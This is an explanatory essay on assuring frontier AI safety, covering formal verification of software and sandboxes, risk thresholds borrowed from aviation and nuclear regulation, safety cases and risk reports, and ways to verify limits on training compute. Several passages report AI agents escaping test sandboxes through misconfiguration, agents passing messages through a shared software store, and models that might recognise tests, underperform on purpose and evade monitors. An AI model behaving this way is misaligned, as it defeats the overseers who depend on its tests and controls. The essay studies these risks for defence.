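Mathematical proof used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

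Nobody has to read those lines or trust the model that wrote them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense, because a program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A person can write such a checker in a few hundred lines. Models can also write proofs for a program to check in pure mathematics. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of a theorem that mathematicians had been working to formalise for years.

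The 123 libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on huge numbers of semi-random inputs. The new proofs cover 239 of these test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show each compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

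The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor (RISC-V) and of the Linux operating system, and only to the parts of each library that the test programs use. They do not establish that a library gives the right answer, so a decompression library that always returned the wrong file without crashing would pass.

Other proofs have covered more demanding properties. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove that the code behind the messaging app Signal meets its encryption guarantees, for example that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The proofs run to 6.5 million lines, but a sceptic would have to examine only the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description they rest on. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes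 a proof about a complete Linux program on the far more common x86 type of processor. Both projects verified the compiled code that runs, so a faulty compiler cannot undermine the result.

Mistakes in the trusted part are still possible. Symbolic Software, a firm in a public dispute with the makers of a verified encryption library, reports in its *Cryspen Series* (2026) that part of the library's formal specification had described a different function from the official standard since August 2024. The developers had also told the checker to assume the relevant proof instead of checking it, so the mismatch between the specification and the code went unnoticed. The software that runs a verified program can also contain faults. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified compression program with random inputs revealed a memory error in the runtime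 system of Lean, the language in which the program was written.

AI now does most of the proving. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part is now deciding what to prove and writing down the specifications, models and assumptions. Faster proving therefore helps most where people already know how to do this.

### Can anyone write the model?

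Software is unusually easy to model because engineers design processors to follow written rules. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that predicting whether a molecule will harm people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that scientists do not yet know what much of human RNA does.

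Harm is also difficult to define. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule such as "never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on the person and the situation. Developers could substitute something measurable, but a capable AI system optimising hard for the substitute may find actions that satisfy it and still do harm.

They give three replies to the first objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. An AI system that could carry out a complicated plan to seize power would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible by the time such systems exist. Finally, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

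The second argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs a model accurate enough for one plan to succeed, whereas a verifier needs one that covers every plan the attacker might try. An AI system's model of the world may also be spread across billions of weights in a form that no human can audit. The third argument correctly shows that other methods have the same problem, but a formal model with a large and unknown chance of being wrong still gives a weak guarantee.

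A better reply is that a model does not have to be accurate if it is conservative. The tank's model only set a maximum rate at which the water could rise, and it put no limit on what the AI could request. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. The model would list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier would check every case. The software proofs of 2026 do this with inputs. They show that no file under 64 MB can violate the proven property, so even an AI system far more intelligent than any human could not write one that does.

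Such proofs work only for narrow questions. If a proof's model of the world allows people to do anything, it allows an employee to carry the weights out of the building, so it cannot be used to prove that the weights are secure. Engineers could plausibly prove that a DNA synthesis machine will not make any sequence from a fixed list of pathogens. Proving that it will not make any dangerous sequence, including new ones that an AI has designed, would require knowledge of biology that Hatfield-Dodds says nobody has. The narrow proof is useful, but it does not limit the total risk of an engineered pandemic.

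### Which parts of a training run are provable now

The best candidate for a proof is the sandbox that holds an agent during training and testing. Its specification can be short, stating that the agent can reach only certain files and services. The proof needs a mathematical model of only the computers and networks, without assuming anything about how the agent behaves. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* (2026) recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the less risky targets for verification. A purpose-built sandbox could stay within that size, but the complete software for a frontier training run, with its operating systems, chip drivers and machine-learning frameworks, is far larger.

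A proof about the sandbox's code alone would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026. Anthropic's models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured the test environment, and the software may have worked as intended. The proof would have to cover the configuration as well, and a computer would have to recheck it after every change. That is feasible, since a configuration is a finite set of rules. The message board at OpenAI is a harder case, because a proof that agents could reach only approved services might have held the whole time. To prevent it, someone would have had to realise beforehand that the shared software store could carry messages, and forbid that in the specification.

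The Signal proofs suggest that the encryption and access control protecting the model's weights could also be verified. Verification would stop a thief who relies on a software bug, but not an employee with legitimate access or an attacker who exploits hardware behavior that the proof doesn't cover. Attackers have already broken into some verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

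Only some properties of a monitoring system can be proved. Engineers could prove that every action an agent takes passes through a monitor first, and that the action is stopped if the monitor raises an alarm. But they could not prove that the monitor recognises dangerous actions, because it is usually a neural network too and nobody has a formal definition of "dangerous". Proofs about the training program are limited in a similar way. They could establish that the program adjusts the weights exactly as the designers' equations require, but nobody can tell from those equations what the model will learn.

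Researchers still cannot prove that a trained model will behave safely. They can prove some properties of neural networks that can be stated in terms of inputs and outputs, but nobody can state "does not help anyone build a biological weapon" in that form. Faster theorem proving does not solve this problem, because there is no formal statement to prove.

Proofs are most useful before release, when a model has few permitted ways to affect the world. If a proof showed that software alone cannot break the sandbox's rules, the model would be able to escape only if the proof's assumptions failed. After release, the model's job is to influence people and operate their computers, so it can cause harm through access that the developer deliberately gave it.

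Within these limits, proofs are unusually easy for outsiders to check. Someone with the code, the specification and the proof can run the checker without trusting the developer. The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries concern open-source code, but a developer's containment software is usually private, so the developer would have to publish it or let an assessor inspect it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as good as the match between the verified model and the system in use. The assessor would therefore also need to confirm that the developer's machines are running the verified code, which a proof about the code cannot show.

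## Setting an acceptable probability and arguing that it is met

Tests cannot establish very small probabilities, and proofs cover only parts of a training run. To limit the rest of the risk, someone has to choose an acceptable probability, estimate the real one, and argue that it is lower. Regulators of airliners and nuclear reactors have worked this way for decades, although they have never relied on the numbers alone.

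### The limits for airliners and reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits for worse failures. Under its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that causes passengers physical distress should happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. A failure that kills or seriously injures a few people should happen at most about once in 10 million hours, and a catastrophic failure, which usually destroys the aircraft, at most about once in a billion.

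The last figure is a share of a larger allowance. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. Engineers assume that about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft, so they allot each one a hundredth of the total.

As well as calculating a probability that meets the limit, the manufacturer must show the FAA that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and must justify its assumptions and data. For emergency escape equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of a probability calculation, because evacuations can happen in so many ways that nobody can calculate how likely each one is.

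The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started from the risk to a reactor's neighbours. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official NRC history, describes the policy that the commission adopted in 1986. Under this policy, the chance that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living within a mile should be at most 0.1 percent of that person's chance of dying in all other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the limit is 1 in 2 million. The NRC also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. A 1983 trial version had limited large core melts to one in 10,000 reactor-years, or about one per century in a country with 100 reactors, but the final version left that limit out.

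These figures were goals, and NRC staff later described the policy as "not a regulation". The commission did not want the goals to be the sole basis for licensing a reactor, and it left sabotage out of the trial version because it had no basis for measuring the risk. That omission matters for AI because much of the danger comes from people who deliberately misuse a model or from a model that works against its developer.

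### Proposals for AI

Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk from a plant as unacceptable if the yearly chance that it kills a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, and as broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) presents this as one way to arrange limits for AI.

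They also sketch a limit for AI, under which a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They leave both amounts blank. Choosing them requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safety may cost and how to handle uncertainty, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates and adopting "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, but it doesn't draw explicit red lines either.

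The AI Futures Project named a risk ceiling of 1 percent a month. Over a year, that allows a risk more than 100,000 times the NRC's guideline for a large release of radiation, and the outcome would be far worse.

A single acceptable probability cannot suit disasters of every size. Suppose a society accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that an accident kills 50 people, which is an average of 0.005 deaths a year. For the extinction of eight billion people, the same average would allow a yearly chance of only about 6 in 10 trillion. Regulators therefore often draw a curve that permits lower frequencies for higher death tolls. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed going further by giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. No known test, proof or calculation could show that a frontier training run meets a limit of 6 in 10 trillion.

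### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company might promise to add certain safeguards before releasing any model that can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Testers can measure what a model can do, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what resources they have and how well society has prepared, and these are much harder to measure.

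Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are still too unreliable for deciding whether a company may go ahead. They recommend that a company first choose a risk threshold, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and use those capabilities as triggers for its decisions. The FAA treats escape equipment similarly, but it sets the requirements for manufacturers, whereas AI companies mostly set their own.

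If a company sets a capability threshold without first setting an acceptable probability of catastrophe, the threshold still implies one, but nobody outside the company can tell what it is, and the company may not know either. Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. They point out that this can make a threshold too strict as well as too lax.

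*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

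None of the 12 companies stated how probable a given harm could be before it became unacceptable. OpenAI and xAI both define severe harm without attaching a probability, though xAI's definition starts at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned models because it considered its thresholds in that area exploratory. No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

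One of the most precise thresholds in the review was OpenAI's for AI that improves itself. A model would cross it by producing a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. This is fairly easy to check, but it doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe would then be.

The scores rate documents, so a company could score badly despite doing careful work in private, or score well with a threshold that is far too high. SaferAI, the organisation of Stelling and colleagues, had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Neither problem affects the finding about probabilities, since anyone can check whether the policies give a number.

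### Marginal risk

Some policies limit only a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline. This is reasonable because withholding a new model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already free to download. Raman and colleagues also recommend judging increases in risk against a suitable base case, but the result depends heavily on which base case is chosen.

Whether a developer stays within a limit on added risk can depend on the baseline. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is 10 in 10,000 in a world without AI, 18 in 10,000 with existing models, and 20 in 10,000 once a new model comes out. If the limit is an increase of 5 in 10,000, the developer fails when the baseline is a world without AI, because the increase is 10 in 10,000, but passes when the baseline is existing models, because the increase is only 2 in 10,000.

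Risk can also build up when the baseline moves with each release. Five releases in a row could each add 2 in 10,000 and stay under the limit, but together add 10 in 10,000. If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can truthfully say that withholding its own would have made no difference because the other would still be available, even though the two models together caused the whole increase in risk.

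Stelling and colleagues found clauses about marginal risk in the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. The version of Anthropic's policy they reviewed, since replaced, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the threats on its list.

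The NRC's goals also use a baseline, but it consists of the accidents and cancers that people face from other causes, so reactor operators cannot shift it by building more reactors. AI regulators could get a similar effect by fixing the baseline at the tools available in a particular year. The comparison would become harder over time, but small increases would no longer raise the baseline.

### Building an estimate

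Checking that a limit is met requires an estimate of the risk. The usual tool is a risk model, which traces how a cause could lead to harm. An analyst chooses a scenario, divides it into steps, and gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole scenario. Historical records and experiments can supply some of the figures, and experts have to estimate the rest.

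In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the harm is a biological attack that kills more than 50 people within a year of a model's release. The experts are fairly sure how many groups will attempt an attack and how deadly one would be, but their estimates for the other two steps could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that seriously try to use the model for an attack | 10 | 10 | 10 |
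| Chance that a group gets past the safeguards | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that it then makes a working weapon | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance that an attack with the weapon kills more than 50 people | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| **Expected number of such attacks in the year** | **1 in 100,000** | **1 in 1,000** | **1 in 10** |

When the expected number is this small, it is nearly the same as the probability of at least one attack. The middle estimate is

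10 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

Two steps in the estimate are each uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, so the highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the lowest estimate is a tenth of the limit and the highest is 1,000 times the limit.

Reporting only the middle estimate would understate the risk. If each of the two doubtful probabilities is equally likely to be at its low, middle or high value, the average over the nine combinations is about 1 in 73, nearly 14 times the middle estimate. About four fifths of that average comes from the one combination in which both are high. The NRC uses averages for its safety goals, and an AI regulator that did the same would reject this model even though the experts' best guess at every step gives a much lower figure. The developer would do best to study the two doubtful steps, because better figures for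 the others would hardly change the average.

An analyst can also work backwards from the limit to a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. With the safeguards at their middle value, the threshold would be the level of help that gave a group that got past them a 1 in 500 chance of making a weapon, because the risk would then fall to 1 in 10,000. A more capable model would need better safeguards. If the chance of making a weapon were 1 in 50, the safeguards could let through only 1 group in 200. A developer that wanted a margin of safety could assume the high value for that chance, 1 in 5, in which case the safeguards could let through only 1 group in 2,000.

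An estimate of the total risk adds up the risks from all the scenarios, and any scenario that nobody has thought of counts as zero. Koessler and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to list every scenario for a general-purpose technology, and suggest starting with a few important ones. Even if every figure in such a model is right, its total is only the minimum risk, so it can't guarantee that the risk is below an acceptable level. Looking for missing scenarios would help, but almost every company in Stelling and colleagues' review scored zero on plans to identify new kinds of risk.

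Estimates of accident probability can be unstable even in a mature industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, pointed to two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same reactor design and the same operator. In the original calculations, an accident was 13 times as likely at one plant as at the other, and recalculations reduced the difference to a factor of two. Nuclear engineers can correct their figures with decades of records from similar reactors, while analysts of frontier AI have only a few years of records, mostly from weaker models.

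### Safety cases

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system set out why they think it is safe enough for a particular use, and show how their evidence supports that conclusion. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from aerospace to healthcare have since adopted them.

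A safety case needs an objective, a scope, evidence and an argument. For the invented model above, the objective might be a yearly chance of at most 1 in 10,000 that it contributes to a biological attack with more than 50 deaths. The scope would cover one version of the model, running on the developer's servers with certain filters switched on. The evidence could include the results of attempts to break the filters and trials of how much the model helps novices. The argument consists of the reasons why this evidence supports the objective.

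Developers can easily neglect the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example in which the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Suppose the evidence is that a model failed a set of hacking tests. This supports the claim only if the tests were no harder than real attacks, the testers brought out the model's full ability, and criminals could not improve it with better tools. Developers making an explicit argument would have to state these assumptions, and critics could then challenge them.

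Stelling and colleagues name three main types of safety argument for frontier AI. Inability arguments try to show that the model cannot do the harm, for example because it fails at essential steps in making a weapon even when specialists try to draw out its best performance. These arguments suit weak models and stop working as capabilities improve. They can also fail earlier if a model deliberately does badly on the tests.

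In a control argument, the developer accepts that a model may be capable of harm and argues that safeguards such as filters, monitoring and sandboxes will prevent it. To support this, the developer can hire people to attack the safeguards and can prove some properties of the software. The attack tests are convincing only if the testers are as skilled as real attackers. If the concern is a misaligned model, the attacker is the model itself, so testers have to elicit its best attempts to evade the monitors or escape.

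Alignment arguments are meant to show that the model would not attempt the harm even if it could. The evidence for them is the weakest, because an untrustworthy model that recognises tests would behave well in them, just as a trustworthy model would. They also give no protection against someone who steals the weights and retrains the model. In Stelling and colleagues' review, companies' plans for protecting against loss of control had a median score of only 6 percent.

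### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in publishing arguments of this kind. In October 2025 it released a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and in February 2026 its first full Risk Report. The full report assesses several kinds of catastrophic risk, using what Anthropic knows about its models' capabilities and its own protective measures. In the section on automated research and development, Anthropic argues that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was "very low".

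METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on automated R&D, with access to unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is a judgement about the argument, and it could be correct even if the risk is very low.

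Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which was evidence that Anthropic did not have when it released the model.

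Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August 2026, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to a news report on Webull, the company said that its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but that it chose the higher rating because of uncertainty, due partly to the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The decision was sensible, but it exposes a weakness in the written arguments, which did not reflect the doubt that real events had raised. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, adds that the company was also less sure about automated research, because its models had become too good for its best task-based tests to measure further progress.

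The August report also disclosed a gap in the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters did not cover a large number of contractors' conversations (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). The February report came out during that period, before Anthropic had noticed the gap. An argument that relies on a safeguard needs regular evidence that the safeguard is switched on everywhere it should be.

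It is also difficult to hold a company to "low" or "very low". One reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and nobody can tell from these words whether the change in August meant that the risk had doubled or increased a hundredfold. But a precise figure would have suggested knowledge that Anthropic did not have. A range like the one in the invented example would avoid both problems, and readers could see which assumptions made it so wide.

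Outsiders learned about the filters because Anthropic decided to tell them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, praises the company for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The praise assumes that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst, which readers of a company's own report cannot check.

Two changes in 2026 gave outsiders somewhat more power. In April, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. METR also began writing its own assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, which reports about a model's release can easily miss. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private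 information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier evaluations, though METR still depended on their willingness to take part.

### Objections to safety cases

People can place too much confidence in a long argument. If a safety case depends on five independent claims, and each is 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 59 percent. A developer can do better with several arguments that are each sufficient alone. If three such arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000.

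For AI, the errors could easily be related. The FAA requires aircraft manufacturers to look for common causes that could defeat several protections at once, and a model that recognises tests could be such a cause. It might deliberately underperform on capability tests, behave well whenever it seemed to be under test, and try to evade the monitors only in real use. The inability, control and alignment arguments would then fail together, and multiplying their separate chances of failure would give a figure far too low.

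Another objection is that the developer writes the safety case and usually wants to release the model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose view Feakins and colleagues discuss, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Koessler and colleagues warn that a numerical limit can reward companies for producing low risk estimates, although it also prevents them from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable.

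Some AI researchers have suggested that a regulator should read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities including the UK's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected this method, and that its inventors meant it to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Outside reviewers such as METR can serve part of the same purpose by looking for the weakest claims in the developer's safety case.

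Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think that AI researchers have misunderstood them. Most AI safety cases are made after the model exists, and argue that it is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong. Aerospace engineers instead make a system safe through design decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step. Safety engineers call a document that merely approves a finished product "paper safety". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that AI safety practices often do not fit established risk management and may undermine it.

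Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. The developer would log each hazard and what it did about it. For biological weapons, it might record that it could not remove all the relevant information from the training data, so it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and that it added further safeguards because this training was imperfect. Such a case would also cover testing, which is when the break-ins of 2026 happened.

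However, the comparison with aerospace is limited, because an engineer can calculate how a thicker part will change the stress on an engine, whereas an AI developer cannot calculate how a change in the training data will affect a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an engine. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. A log of hazards would still let an inspector check whether the developer had considered a danger before training began, which is much easier than checking the finished model's goals.

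Every safety case leaves some risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing extinction, the harm is so large that the risk can look infinite, and no amount of safety work would be enough. They propose using the British rule for nuclear plants, under which whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when the cost of doing more becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a frontier model, the developer would usually make that judgment, weighing what it pays for more safety work against a danger that falls mostly on other people.

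## Limits on the training run itself, and how outsiders could check them

A safety case depends on judgements about how a model will behave, which the developer usually makes. A limit on the training run depends on simpler facts, such as how many chips the developer used, for how long and on what data, and outsiders could check these without understanding the model. But the size of a run is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be, and better algorithms are making it less reliable.

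### Caps, pauses and stopping rules

The simplest rule is a cap on the total computation in a run. Engineers count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed that the run achieves, times the number of seconds. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the speed of an H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, at about 10^15 FLOP a second. If a developer trains on 100,000 of these chips for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent of their full speed, the total is

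100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A rule can also require the developer to pause and test the model at set points, perhaps each time the total doubles. It can require the developer to stop for good if the tests show that the model has crossed a capability threshold. These rules respond to what the model can do, but they share the problems of other testing, including models that recognise a test. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can also add a great deal of ability, so a developer that pauses during pretraining would have to try some reinforcement learning on a copy to find out what the paused model could become.

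A cap limits the size of a training run. To claim that it also limits the probability of a catastrophe, someone has to argue that runs below the cap are safe enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four draft schemes for international limits, whose strict caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold range suggests that nobody can yet make that argument with any precision.

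### Counting chips

An outsider can work out the most training an owner could do just by counting the owner's chips. Anyone with fewer than about 3,200 H100s cannot reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, even at full speed. The figure is about half that if the run uses 8-bit numbers, which the chips process roughly twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. The owner declares the serial number and location of every chip, and inspectors visit to check the list against the machines. The inspectors learn nothing about the model, and the main expense is their time.

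The count fails if the owner has unlisted chips. Inspectors could start tracking new chips at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Chips already in use are harder to account for. Using public sources, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. If those were as fast as H100s and somebody gathered them in one place, they could complete the 90-day run above in nine days.

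### Power and network measurements

Large sites are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four sites below that level. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

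A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could break a cap of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days if the chips ran at 40 percent of full speed. Koopmanschap and Barten add that an owner who tries to hide a site might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their 10,000-chip threshold for reliable detection comes from a single analysis of public images, however, and intelligence agencies may do better.

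At a known site, a power meter shows when the chips are busy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how inspectors could convert energy use into approximate FLOP. The method reveals few secrets, and it is cheap because data centres already record power, chip-hours and network traffic for billing. But inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling using power readings alone.

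Network measurements can provide more detail. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that taps every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a hash of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but cannot be turned back into the data. The inspector keeps the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where the two sides can rerun the computation without the inspector seeing any of it. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing this, however much traffic there was.

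The device is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving the building over the network. It does not prevent the training itself, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out on a disk. The design also leaves the rerunning to other researchers, and AI computations are difficult to rerun exactly. In June 2026 the device was still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

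### Chip logs and recomputed samples

Under Shavit's proposal, built-in software on each chip would save a hash, at random moments, of whatever part of the model's weights was in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a full transcript of the run, including the training data, the settings and regular checkpoints (saved copies of all the weights). Inspectors would choose chips at random, check them for signs of tampering and read the hashes.

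For each hash, the developer must provide a training transcript that leads to the matching weights. The two sides check it on a small cluster of computers that both trust, with no outside connection. They rerun a few segments of the training, each from the checkpoint before it, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The results match only approximately because hardware introduces small random differences. If the transcript passes, it shows how large the run was and which data went into it, without the inspector needing to see the data or the weights.

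The number of chips to inspect follows from the same arithmetic as the number of tests in a clean record. Suppose a forbidden run must use at least a share x of the developer's chips for T days, and that each chip saves f snapshots a day on average. A chip in the run has saved at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−fT), so a randomly chosen chip exposes the run with probability

q = x(1 − e^(−fT)).

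The chance that s chips all fail to expose it is (1 − q)^s. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

A developer with 100,000 H100s would need at least 3.9 percent of them to reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP in a 30-day run. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of the chips used will have saved at least one during the run, so q, the share of all the developer's chips that hold a snapshot from it, is about 3.7 percent. Inspectors would then have to examine 62 chips a month for a 90 percent chance of catching the run. The developer gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more months in which to find one of them.

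This calculation applies to runs that reach twice the cap. A snapshot from the first 10^25 operations doesn't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there. To catch smaller violations, inspectors can do the calculation for half the cap, which roughly doubles the sample.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about twice as many AI chips as Shavit assumed, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed. Developers would also have to store checkpoints, which can each take up terabytes, and would lose some computing time to snapshots and reruns. Shavit does not give a total for this overhead but thinks developers would accept 1 percent much more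 readily than 20 percent.

The proposal is a design with several unsolved problems. Many older chips lack the security features it needs. AI chips are also used for other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for a chip to distinguish that work from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. Most importantly, nobody had a proven method for telling a real transcript from a well-made fake. Shavit suggested that developers commit to their data before training starts, but this does not easily extend to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training.

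### Proofs of training data

A government could check a transcript by repeating the entire run, but it would then spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found a cheaper test. A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. They measure it as

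M = (average loss on unseen passages) − (loss on this passage),

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the transcript is honest, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage. If the developer invented the checkpoint or left the passage out, there should be no jump. A small sample of passages from each segment is enough to estimate how much of the claimed data the developer really used.

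A dishonest developer could also look for a second, innocent-looking run that ends with the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues have the developer commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Their tests caught every type of attack that other researchers had published against similar schemes, and the checks added as little as 1.3 percent to the cost of training.

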